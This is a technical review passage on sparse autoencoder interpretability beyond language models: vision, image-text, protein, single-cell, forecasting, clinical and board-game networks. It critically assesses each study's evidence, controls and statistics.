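Like language SAEs, vision SAEs learn different features when retrained from a different random start. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times with different random starts. They matched the decoder directions one to one across runs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.54 for TopK SAEs.

Their remedy restricts where decoder directions can point. In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere. In an Archetypal SAE, each must be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

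D = WC

The rows of D are the decoder directions. The rows of C are 32,000 typical activation vectors, each the centre of a cluster in the training data. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1. Training adjusts W but leaves C fixed. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction, because the cluster centres do not reach the outer edges of the data.

| SAE on DINOv2 | Explained variance | Similarity between runs |
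|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed Archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed version is far more stable than the TopK SAE and reconstructs the activations almost as well. As in Gerasimov's GPT-2 results, the L1 SAE is more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well.

Some of the stability may come from how the decoders were initialised. In the published pseudocode, each decoder direction starts as one of the cluster centres instead of a random vector. If all four runs used the same centres in the same order, their decoders started out identical, and only the encoders had different random starts. Recomputing the clusters for every run would be a stricter test.

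The relaxed Archetypal SAE's decoder directions also have more in common with each other than the TopK SAE's do. Its decoder has a stable rank of 5.9, compared with 142 for TopK, which means that a single shared direction accounts for about 17% of the decoder's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Unrelated Archetypal features will therefore look somewhat similar between runs, although this probably can't explain a similarity of 0.93.

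A test with known answers gives better evidence for the method. Fel's team made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave each SAE exactly as many features as there were kinds of object. They then checked how accurately the best feature for each object showed whether it was present. On DINOv2, these features were right 94% of the time for the relaxed Archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. The TopK result is not impressive, because in a collection of 20 equally common objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

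### One dictionary for several vision models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 features for DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify photographs. Like the later shared dictionaries for language models, it has a separate encoder and decoder for each network. At every training step, the method picks one network at random, encodes its activations and uses the result to reconstruct all three. If Z_i is the set of feature activations from network i, the loss is

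L = Σ_j ‖A_j − Z_i D_j‖

where A_j contains the activations of network j and D_j its decoder directions.

More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three networks. Similar counts alone don't show that a feature means the same thing in each network, because it could fire 500 times in each on completely different patches. A stricter measure is how often a feature fired in all three networks on the same patch. Among the features that mattered most for reconstruction, this happened in 50% to 80% of cases. The average over a larger group was only 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

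Thasarathan's team also found that features that often fired in all three networks at once were more important for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among the most frequent ones. Frequency alone could produce much of this correlation, because a feature that fires often has more chances to fire in all three networks and also contributes more to the average reconstruction.

As with crosscoders, joint training favours shared features from the start. Only 23% of the shared dictionary's features for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in an SAE trained separately on that network.

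The low overlap between jointly and separately trained SAEs is weak evidence that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss, since two ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 also had an average similarity of only 0.54 in the Archetypal experiments. Comparing each separately trained SAE with a retrained copy of itself would show how much of the difference comes from joint training.

Some features fired only in DINOv2 and responded to lines meeting at a vanishing point, tilted views or the corners of boxes. Some features specific to SigLIP responded to both pictures and writing related to the same concept. This fits how the two networks learned, since DINOv2 compares different views of an image and SigLIP matches images with text.

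### Whether image and text features coincide

A model that handles both images and text could represent a dog and the word "dog" with the same feature or with two separate ones. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature is shared, since it fired on photographs as well as text. Olson and colleagues saw similar overlaps in LLaVA but describe their evidence as preliminary.

Kravets and colleagues show that overlap is not automatic. They first trained the map from images to the language model in the usual way, without their extra loss term, and measured how well the text SAE reconstructed image patches in each layer. Reconstruction was poor in Gemma's early layers and good only near the end, and it was poor in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The usual training therefore gave Llama usable image vectors that its text features could not reconstruct well. Llama may represent images differently from text,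 or the text SAE may lack the right features because it was not trained on image activations.

With the extra loss term, the text SAE reconstructed image patches well from the first layer in both families of models. This is close to what the term trains it to do, but features with irrelevant labels could in principle also give a low loss. The team therefore asked a language model whether at least one of the labels of the three most active features in each layer described something in the picture. For Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, this was true about three times as often with the extra term as without it.

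Requiring only one correct label out of three is a lenient standard, and common labels would sometimes fit by chance. Testing the same labels on unrelated pictures would show how often. The successful edits with DINOv2 are stronger evidence, because they show that directions learned from text also control how the model describes an image. But the researchers had deliberately aligned this model, so the edits don't show that image-text models normally share features between pictures and text.

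Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained one dictionary on both image patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL, without changing the model. A feature in such a dictionary can fire on both, but it doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in each. Liao et al. found that features often fired on scattered parts of an image. For instance, a feature for a park bench also fired on grass.

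One version of the SAE first uses the model's attention to group related neighbouring patches. It then adds two penalties, one that encourages a feature to cover a whole region and another that encourages different regions to use different features. In one layer, the overlap between features and recognisable regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match.

To compare each feature's meaning in images and text, Liao's team had one model describe the image regions that activated it. A second model summarised the images and the text separately and judged whether the summaries agreed. In an early layer, the share of features with matching summaries rose by 4.3% with the penalties. These applied only to images, so part of the mismatch probably came from untidy visual features rather than from a real difference in how the model under study represents pictures and words.

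With an ordinary SAE, the average monosemanticity score in a middle layer was 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that features with a single meaning are harder to learn for images. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because the score depends on which encoder measures similarity. When Pach's team measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the average score for the same neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48. A fair comparison would first subtract the score that random pairs of images or texts receive.

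## Protein and single-cell models

People can't easily look at the amino acid sequences or lists of active genes that activate a feature and guess what they have in common, as they can with images. But researchers can check features against the large databases biologists have built of what particular proteins and genes do.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns by predicting amino acids hidden from it. A single-cell model takes as input the genes that are active in one cell, with each gene as a token. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives their activity levels as numbers. Each was trained on data from about 30 million cells.

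An annotation is a database entry that assigns a property to a protein or gene. For example, the protein database Swiss-Prot marks which amino acids bind a metal ion. Annotations provide an independent check on a feature's meaning, as did the program that Bricken and colleagues used to detect Arabic script. But the databases are incomplete, so a feature that seems to fire in the wrong place may be responding to a property that nobody has recorded.

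### Scoring protein features

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 protein model, which has 8 million parameters and 320 neurons per layer. Each SAE has 10,240 features. The paper compared these features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, including binding sites and domains (sections of a protein that fold as a unit).

Ordinary scoring, which counts individual amino acids, would penalise narrow features. One feature fires on just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It fires nowhere else, so its specificity is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, which would give it an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere in it. The feature fired in all 45 domains in the test set, which raises its F1 score to 1.

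They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The table shows the highest counts for any layer. The last column is a control, for which they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model.

| | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
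| Units that match a concept | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The raw counts exaggerate the advantage over neurons, because each SAE has 32 times as many units. As a share of all units, the best results are about 25% for features and 14% for neurons. The number of different concepts matched is more informative, but a larger set of units has more chances to match each concept. Scoring 10,240 random directions in the same layer would show how much set size matters.

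The shuffled model's SAEs had hundreds of features for single amino acids, much like the single-token features in random language models, but none for the biological concepts.

Some apparent false positives turned out to be missing annotations in Swiss-Prot. For example, one feature that fires on a short pattern called a Nudix box also fired on a protein that Swiss-Prot doesn't label as having one. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein.

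Fewer than a fifth of all features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou also had Claude describe a random sample of 1,200 features and predict how strongly each would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, but Claude could also read the proteins' database entries, so the result does not reflect the descriptions alone.

### Steering a repeating pattern

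Collagen, a protein in skin and tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou found three features that activate on this pattern. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine at one position and a hidden amino acid three positions later, then increased the features' activations on that glycine only.

The predicted probability of glycine also rose at the hidden position. The effect reached later repeats but weakened with each one. Three other features, which fire on glycine in general, changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers raised them.

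The edit changed a prediction elsewhere in the sequence, which shows that later layers can use these directions to continue the pattern. But the test covers only three hand-picked features and a very simple pattern. Simon and Zou chose this pattern because success is easy to measure, which is not true of most biological functions.

Models that predict a protein's shape could make more complex edits easier to check. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained Matryoshka SAEs on a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from this model's activations, so researchers can edit a feature and see whether the predicted shape changes.

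### ESMC and enzyme classes

In 2026, the research organisation Biohub released SAEs for ESMC, a newer family of protein models with up to 6 billion parameters. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, the most studied SAE has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active on each amino acid. AI agents wrote a description of every feature.

Biohub explains that the agents based these descriptions on protein databases. The descriptions are useful for browsing, but their agreement with the databases is not independent evidence that the features are meaningful.

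*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features help predict what an enzyme does. It uses 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes, with a fifth of the enzymes held back for testing. One of the baselines is BLASTp, a standard program that searches for similar known proteins.

| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
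| Classifier using three-letter pieces of the sequence | 57.3% |
| Classifier using the 64 most active features | 78.9% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% |
| Classifier using the active features and their strengths | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 12.6% of the test enzymes. For these, the classifier with 64 features still included the right class among its top five predictions 62.1% of the time.

So the features contain information about function beyond close resemblance to a known enzyme. Hu's team did not report a classifier trained directly on ESMC's activations, so the comparison does not show that the SAE added anything. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) included this baseline in an earlier test on cells, and reported 86% accuracy in predicting cell types from SAE features and 87% from the original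 neurons.

### Features for pairs of amino acids

Some structure-prediction models, such as Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, have a vector for every pair of tokens as well as for every token. With 500 tokens, Boltz-2 has 250,000 pair vectors, so giving each pair its own set of active features would produce far too many sets to inspect.

Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, gave each token a single set of features that must reconstruct both kinds of vector. They first compressed the table of pairs into a short summary of each token's role in it. The encoder combines this summary with the token's own vector to produce the feature activations h_i. The decoder then calculates

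ŝ_i = D_s h_i + b_s

ẑ_ij = D_row h_i + D_col h_j + b_z

where ŝ_i is the reconstruction for token i and ẑ_ij is the reconstruction for the pair i and j. Each feature therefore has three decoder directions, one for the token and two for its roles in pairs.

This greatly reduces the number of features, but it limits what they can represent. The second formula always gives ẑ_12 + ẑ_34 = ẑ_14 + ẑ_32, because both sides add the same parts. Suppose one number in each pair vector is 1 if the two amino acids are bonded and 0 otherwise. If amino acid 1 is bonded to 2, and 3 to 4, that number should add up to 2 on the left side and 0 on the right, but the formula makes the two sums equal. The features can therefore mark which amino acids form bonds, but the reconstruction cannot fully represent which ones are bonded to each other.

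The table shows the share of annotated concepts that at least one unit detected with an F1 score of 0.5 or more. The last column uses a lenient rule like InterPLM's, under which a unit needs to fire only once in each group of bound molecules.

| Units | Sensitivity counted by token | Sensitivity counted by group of molecules |
|---|---|---|
| PairSAE features, layer 33 of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
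| PairSAE features, layer 64 of Boltz-2 | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| Neurons in ESM-2 | 0.8% | 19.7% |

The best PairSAE result is about 36 times the neurons' result under the strict rule, but less than three times under the lenient one. The SAE and the neurons also come from different networks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the SAE. Neurons in Boltz-2 itself would be a better baseline.

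Migliorini's team also used 291 of the 16,384 features to predict how tightly Boltz-2 expects molecules to bind, and these features explained about 53% of the variance. The team could not label most of the influential features because they fired on the small molecules, which have few annotations. The team did not test steering.

### Whether a match shows use

A match between a feature and an annotation doesn't show that the network uses the feature, just as a good description of a language model's feature doesn't show that the model uses it. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, similarly notes that attention patterns matching a protein's structure don't prove that the model relies on structure for its predictions.

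Laboratory data can provide a stronger check than a database. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used experiments that measure how mutations affect a protein. The protein lost more function when a mutation weakened an annotated feature at more positions. The researchers had not used the experimental results to train the features.

This is good evidence that the features track something biologically important, but it doesn't show that ESM-2 uses those features. A mutation changes the model's input and therefore many activations at once, whereas the glycine experiment edited only the chosen features.

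Annotations can also be used in training. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary SAE features in protein models often mix several concepts. They reserve some features for chosen concepts and train each one to fire on proteins annotated with its concept. They report closer matches to biological concepts and successful steering. However, because the training encourages these matches, they are weaker evidence of what the network represents on its own.

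### Atlases of Geneformer and scGPT

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. The two resulting atlases together contain more than 107,000 live features.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features in total | 82,525 | 24,527 |
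| Average explained variance | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features matching an annotation | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Range across layers | 45–59% | 29–34% |

To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and compared them with groups of related genes in five databases. If a group contains 100 of 2,000 genes, one of the 20 should belong to it by chance, on average. A group counts as a match if it contains many more of the 20 than that, after a correction for the number of groups tested. For example, one feature's top genes are involved in cell division.

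The total of 82,525 adds up the features in 18 dictionaries whose size Kendiukhov chose, and the same concept can appear in several layers. The total is therefore not a count of separate concepts in Geneformer, although he treats it as one. He reports that 99.8% of the features do not line up with any of the 50 main axes of variation in their layer, and takes this as evidence of massive superposition. But the 18 layers have only 900 such axes in total, so about 98.9% of the features would have no match even if each axis matched one feature.

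The atlases also lack a comparison with neurons or with a network with random weights. Claye and colleagues compare features with neurons in scGPT and in scVI, another single-cell model. An immunologist examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret. But nearly half of the features could not be interpreted, either by the expert or through an automated comparison with known gene groups.

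Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer uses its features by ablating 50 well-annotated ones in layer 11, one at a time. The median feature affected the model's predictions for genes in its annotated group 2.36 times as much as those for other genes. Some of this difference is expected, because features are annotated based on the genes on which they fire, and ablation directly changes those same tokens. The glycine test avoided this problem by measuring the effect at another position.

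In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, so there was no sign of a specific effect. However, Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' real activity levels and instead set every gene to 1 for this test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how scGPT uses its features on real cells.

### The gene-silencing test

Genes active in the same cells do not necessarily control each other. A transcription factor is a protein that switches other genes on or off. Biologists can study this regulation with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which silences a chosen gene in living cells. If Geneformer represents regulation, silencing a transcription factor should change features related to the genes it controls.

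Kendiukhov tested this as follows:

1. Take real cells in which researchers had silenced one of 100 genes, using 20 cells per gene. Of these genes, 48 produce transcription factors with known targets.
2. Run the cells through Geneformer and record the SAE features in layer 11.
3. Find the features whose activations differ clearly from those in untreated cells.
4. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of these features include more of its known targets than expected by chance.

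Silencing a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, but it changed features related to the gene's targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%). If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three would pass by chance.

The original SAE was trained only on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from several tissues. With the new SAE, 5 of the 48 passed (10.4%), but none of these were among the original three. This makes it even more likely that the few successes were due to chance.

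Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is the bottleneck. The second SAE makes narrow training data a less likely explanation, but others remain. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each silenced gene, which left few chances to find the right targets. Databases of gene regulation are also incomplete, and a different dictionary size or sparsity level might separate the information better.

A useful control would apply the same kind of test directly to the measured gene activity, without Geneformer. If a transcription factor's known targets don't stand out in those data, even a perfect model could fail the test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that Geneformer represents gene regulation, but does not rule this out. Kendiukhov did not run this test on scGPT.

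### Circuits shared by two models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, looked for connections between features in different layers. He chose 90 to 120 richly annotated features and used 200 cells for each of four combinations of model, SAE and cell type. He ablated each feature and measured every feature in the later layers that have an SAE, rather than using the gradient-based methods applied to language models.

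For each later feature, he divided its average change by the standard deviation of the change. Two features counted as connected if the result had an absolute value above 0.5 and the change had the same direction in more than 70% of cells. This gave 96,892 connections. Because the average is divided by the standard deviation, a tiny change can count if it is nearly the same in every cell.

Between 65% and 89% of the connections were negative, meaning that ablating the first feature weakened the second. The first feature therefore normally supports the second, although the study calls these connections "inhibitory".

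To compare Geneformer with scGPT, Kendiukhov replaced the features in each connection with the biological processes in their annotations, which produced pairs such as DNA repair followed by cell division. The two models shared 1,142 pairs, 10.6 times the chance level of about 107, which he estimated by shuffling the labels. The shared pairs were about a third of the pairs found in scGPT. Some link very similar processes, such as the production of cholesterol and the production of sterols, the group of molecules that includes cholesterol.

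He then used the connections to predict how silencing one gene would affect others, and compared the predictions with CRISPRi data for 599 silenced genes.

| Test | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the change predicted correctly | 56.4% | 50% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured strength | 0.038 | 0 |
| Silenced genes whose predicted targets responded unusually often | 36 of 599 | About 30 of 599 |

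Even the 56.4% may overstate what the models have learned, because 50% is the chance rate only if increases and decreases are balanced. Suppose 80% of the predicted changes and 60% of the real ones are decreases. Unrelated predictions would still agree with the real changes in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. Shuffling the predictions among gene pairs would give a better baseline. Connections shared by both models had 57.3% of directions correct, little better than the 56.4%.

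### Why shared connections need not be biological causes

Suppose gene Z switches on both X and Y. Cells with an active X usually have an active Y too, so a model can use X to predict Y. Ablating a feature for X in the model may then weaken a feature for Y. But silencing X in a real cell leaves Y unchanged, because Z still switches Y on.

A second model trained on similar cells can learn the same shortcut. The connection is causal within both models, because ablating the earlier feature changes the later one, but it does not reflect a cause in the cell. Agreement between Geneformer and scGPT is therefore good evidence that both learned the same patterns in gene activity, but weak evidence that both learned how genes are regulated.

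Some of the agreement may also come from the method. Kendiukhov labelled both models from the same databases and started from their most heavily annotated features, which favours well-studied processes. His gene predictions also come from lists of genes that activate the same feature, so they partly reflect the patterns of joint activity that the test was meant to go beyond.

### How far the studies tested each property

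| Property | Protein models | Single-cell models |
|---|---|---|
| Single meaning | Measured against databases | Measured against databases and by an expert |
| Steering | Illustrated | Not tested, though ablation was measured |
| Splitting | Not tested | Not tested |
| Seed stability | Not tested | Not tested |
| Universality | Measured for one pair of models | Measured for pairs of processes, not individual features |
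| Connections | Illustrated by groups of similar directions | Measured within the models |

*Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* measured the universality of features across protein models by comparing ESM-2 with ESM-3, a later model that handles structure as well as sequence. It found that 78% of features converged between the two, compared with 14.2% in a shuffled control. The models belong to the same family, so this is a weaker test than comparing unrelated models.

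InterPLM describes both general and specific features. One feature fires almost only on the barrel-shaped part of a particular group of receptors, while two features with similar directions also fire on other barrel-shaped proteins. But all three come from one dictionary, so they do not show that a broad feature splits as the dictionary grows.

Biohub expects features to split, so that one feature for all metal-binding sites might be replaced by separate features for zinc, calcium and iron-sulphur clusters, but it does not report this as a result. The released SAEs would allow a proper test, because they include dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features for the same layer at several fixed sparsity levels. Claye's team also trained SAEs of several sizes, but they increased the number of active features along with the dictionary size and did not trace features from one size to the next.

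None of these studies retrained an SAE with only the random initialization changed. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings and kept the one that best matched the annotations. Claye and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two collections of immune cells. Some features matched closely and had similar interpretations, and scVI's features were more stable than scGPT's. scGPT's inputs from the two collections shared only about 250 genes, so the lower stability may come from the data rather than the SAE.

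## Time-series and board-game models

Researchers can check features in forecasting and game models against things they can calculate exactly, such as the slope of a curve or the piece on a given square. With image models they have to judge features by eye, and with protein models they have to rely on incomplete databases.

### Labelling features in Chronos

Chronos is a family of general-purpose forecasting models. They rescale each number in a series, assign it to one of 4,096 bins and treat the bin as a token. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained TopK SAEs at six points in the 710-million-parameter version. Each SAE has 8,192 features, 64 of which are active at a time.

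Mishra labelled the features by running the model on artificial series with known properties, such as a trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden jump. Each feature took the label of the property that correlated best with its activation. The 83% of features with only weak correlations stayed unlabelled.

In the middle encoder layer, 1,024 features were labelled as upward-jump features and fewer than 10 as downward-jump features. A layer that detects change should need features for both, so the imbalance may come from the artificial series or the labelling rule.

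### The 392 ablations

Chronos produces many possible futures, so its error measure has to score a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this as follows:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average. Lower scores are better. If the true temperature is 20 degrees, a forecast that gives 18 and 22 equal chances scores 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast of exactly 22 scores 2, because it misses by the same amount but includes no uncertainty.

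Mishra ablated features one at a time while Chronos forecast measurements from electricity transformers. All 392 ablations raised the CRPS.

| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Features ablated | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Final | 59.8% | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Final, longer run | 59.8% | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

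The largest harmful effects were in the middle layer, even though the final layer had many labelled features. These effects came from a few features, and the median feature had a more harmful effect in the final layer. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on repeating patterns, but bases this on the most common labels in the middle layer rather than the labels of the features with the most harmful effects.

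The claim that every feature matters is doubtful. In the longer run, removing any one feature raised the CRPS by about 2.37, but removing up to 200 together changed it only from 3.59 to 3.58. These results are consistent if most of the 2.37 comes from replacing the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which happened in every trial. Mishra compared each ablation with the original model, so the measured damage would include this reconstruction error. The error is the same for every feature in a layer, so it can't explain why removing one middle-layer feature did 30 times as much damage as removing the median one.

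### What a control would add

Ablating a feature with an activation of 10 removes a vector of length 10. If removing a random vector of the same length does equal damage, the damage comes from the size of the edit, not from the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions as this kind of control for their steering results, but Mishra reports none.

A feature might have the wrong label even if ablating it worsens forecasts more than ablating a random direction does. If the label "upward jump" is right, ablating the feature should worsen forecasts mainly for series that contain upward jumps.

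In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) used better controls on PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short overlapping stretches. They measured damage relative to the SAE's full reconstruction, so reconstruction error was not counted as damage. They also paired each feature that tracked a pattern, such as slope or volatility, with one that fired about as often but tracked the pattern less well.

The SAE has some features that all variables share and others reserved for a single variable. Ablating the chosen shared features changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as ablating their controls. For the single-variable features, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two. The controls fire about as often as the chosen features but not necessarily as strongly, so activation strength could explain part of the difference.

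Better reconstruction again did not guarantee more meaningful features. On one dataset, Liu and Xie's SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of five designs and a correlation of 0.57 with measurable patterns, while a JumpReLU SAE had the highest error and a correlation of 0.75.

### Intensive-care records

Hospital records are harder to analyse because staff take different measurements at irregular times. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an SAE designed for such data. Each of its 1,280 features combines a few variables, such as blood pressure and lactate, and can be active in up to four time windows.

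The data came from two public databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with 28,626 and 46,140 intensive-care stays of 48 hours each. Five kinds of network predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week.

The baselines were mostly attribution methods, which score how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. To compare the methods, Yeo's team replaced or deleted the measurements that each one ranked highest and recorded how much the prediction changed. The SAE's advantage depended on the test. It did best on four of the five networks when they replaced each measurement with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, but on only one when they used the variable's median and on two when they deleted the measurements. The main comparison has no ordinary SAE, so it doesn't show how much the time windows and variable groups add.

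Four clinicians rated 30 of the automated feature labels, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Some features included unexpected items, such as a type of insulin in a feature for severe acidosis, possibly because diabetic patients often have both. The clinicians saw only labels and examples, so their ratings don't show that the network uses the features.

Yeo and colleagues removed the 26 features that a separate selector ranked as most important for each prediction. This changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170, compared with 0.099 when they removed 26 of the selected features in random order. Unlike the Chronos study, this experiment has a control, although the two sets may differ in size.

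The team also retrained the SAE from different random starts. In 77% of matched pairs, the features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% for random pairs. But the matched features' activation strengths across patients had a correlation of only 0.41. Between SAEs trained on different networks, 78% to 88% of pairs shared variables, but the correlation was lower, at 0.11 to 0.25.

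Yeo's team concludes that the variable groupings come largely from the data. The method may also contribute, because training encourages each feature to use variables from one organ system. Training an SAE on an untrained network would help separate these causes. Both databases come from the same hospital, so it is unclear whether the features would transfer to another hospital's data.

### Rebuilding the board

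Board games allow a stricter test because researchers know the complete state behind each input. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used one model that predicts chess moves and another that predicts moves in Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The models read only the record of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" for chess, so they have to infer where the pieces are.

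The team wrote programs to check properties such as "there is a knight on f3", then scored each SAE in two ways:

- **Coverage.** For each property, find the feature that detects it best and take its F1 score. Coverage is the average of these scores.
- **Board reconstruction.** Use 1,000 games to find features that are at least 95% specific to a property. On 1,000 other games, assume that a property is present whenever one of its features fires, and compare the resulting board with the real one.

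An SAE can do well on reconstruction but poorly on coverage. Suppose four features each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never elsewhere. Together they identify the knight every time, but each has perfect specificity and only 25% sensitivity, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs for each game. The table shows the best scores for the positions of pieces.

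| Test | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The SAEs captured much of the board, and the low scores for random networks show that this depended on what the models had learned. The probes did better, so the activations contained almost the whole board and the SAE features missed some of it. But the probes were trained on the correct answers, while the SAEs were trained without labels, which were used only for scoring.

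The random network is an especially useful control for more strategic properties in chess:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage, trained network | SAE coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A fork is available | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The queen score is very high, but a random network does nearly as well, probably because queens tend to be captured as the game goes on and the move number is in the text. The score for giving check is also uninformative. If a player could give check in 35% of positions, a feature that always fired would have an F1 score of 0.52.

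### Later Othello results

These scores are now more than two years old. Bussmann and colleagues later found that Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as four other designs on the same tests. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) compared eight designs on Othello, each with roughly 180 to 260 active features. The SAEs' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, while a linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers chose these SAEs for similar sparsity rather than for the best scores, so the results don't show whether the best SAEs have improved since 2024.

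They also found that the coverage calculation leaves out empty squares but still counts them in the average, so an Othello SAE can score at most 128/192, or 0.667. If this also applied to the 2024 result, the corrected coverage would be about 0.78 instead of 0.52, and the gap between the SAE and the probe would be much smaller.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. This ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% when they measured the distance between SAE feature activations in the best design. A trained probe reached 94%.

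Othello is an awkward test for a sparse method because many facts about the board are true at once. After 30 moves, for example, the board holds 34 discs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that in some layers of a 128-dimensional Othello model, the number of active features approached 128. The paper still treats Othello as a reasonable stand-in for language, but identifies the high number of active features as a key difference from language models.

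The move-reading models also have the same architecture as GPT language models and, like them, learn by predicting the next token. Results from these models show that SAEs can work on data other than natural language, but not that SAEs work on other kinds of network. The same is true of results from Chronos, which is built on the language model T5.

### Chess models that see the board

Other chess models receive the position directly. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, which has one token for each square. They used transcoders and a similar method for attention.

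Three chess players rated how consistently each unit responded, giving transcoder features an average of 4.15 out of 5 and neurons 2.05. Lin and colleagues also checked selected features against the rules of chess. A feature for the opponent's knights had perfect specificity and sensitivity, but one for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen had 67% specificity and only 10% sensitivity. They attribute such low sensitivity to feature splitting, in which each feature covers only some of the cases its label describes.

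They then suppressed features and measured the effects on later features and on the chosen move. In one position, Leela gave an immediately winning move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked another move higher. The links between features suggested that Leela had put too much weight on defending against threats. This is one case study, so it doesn't show how often the method can explain a mistake.

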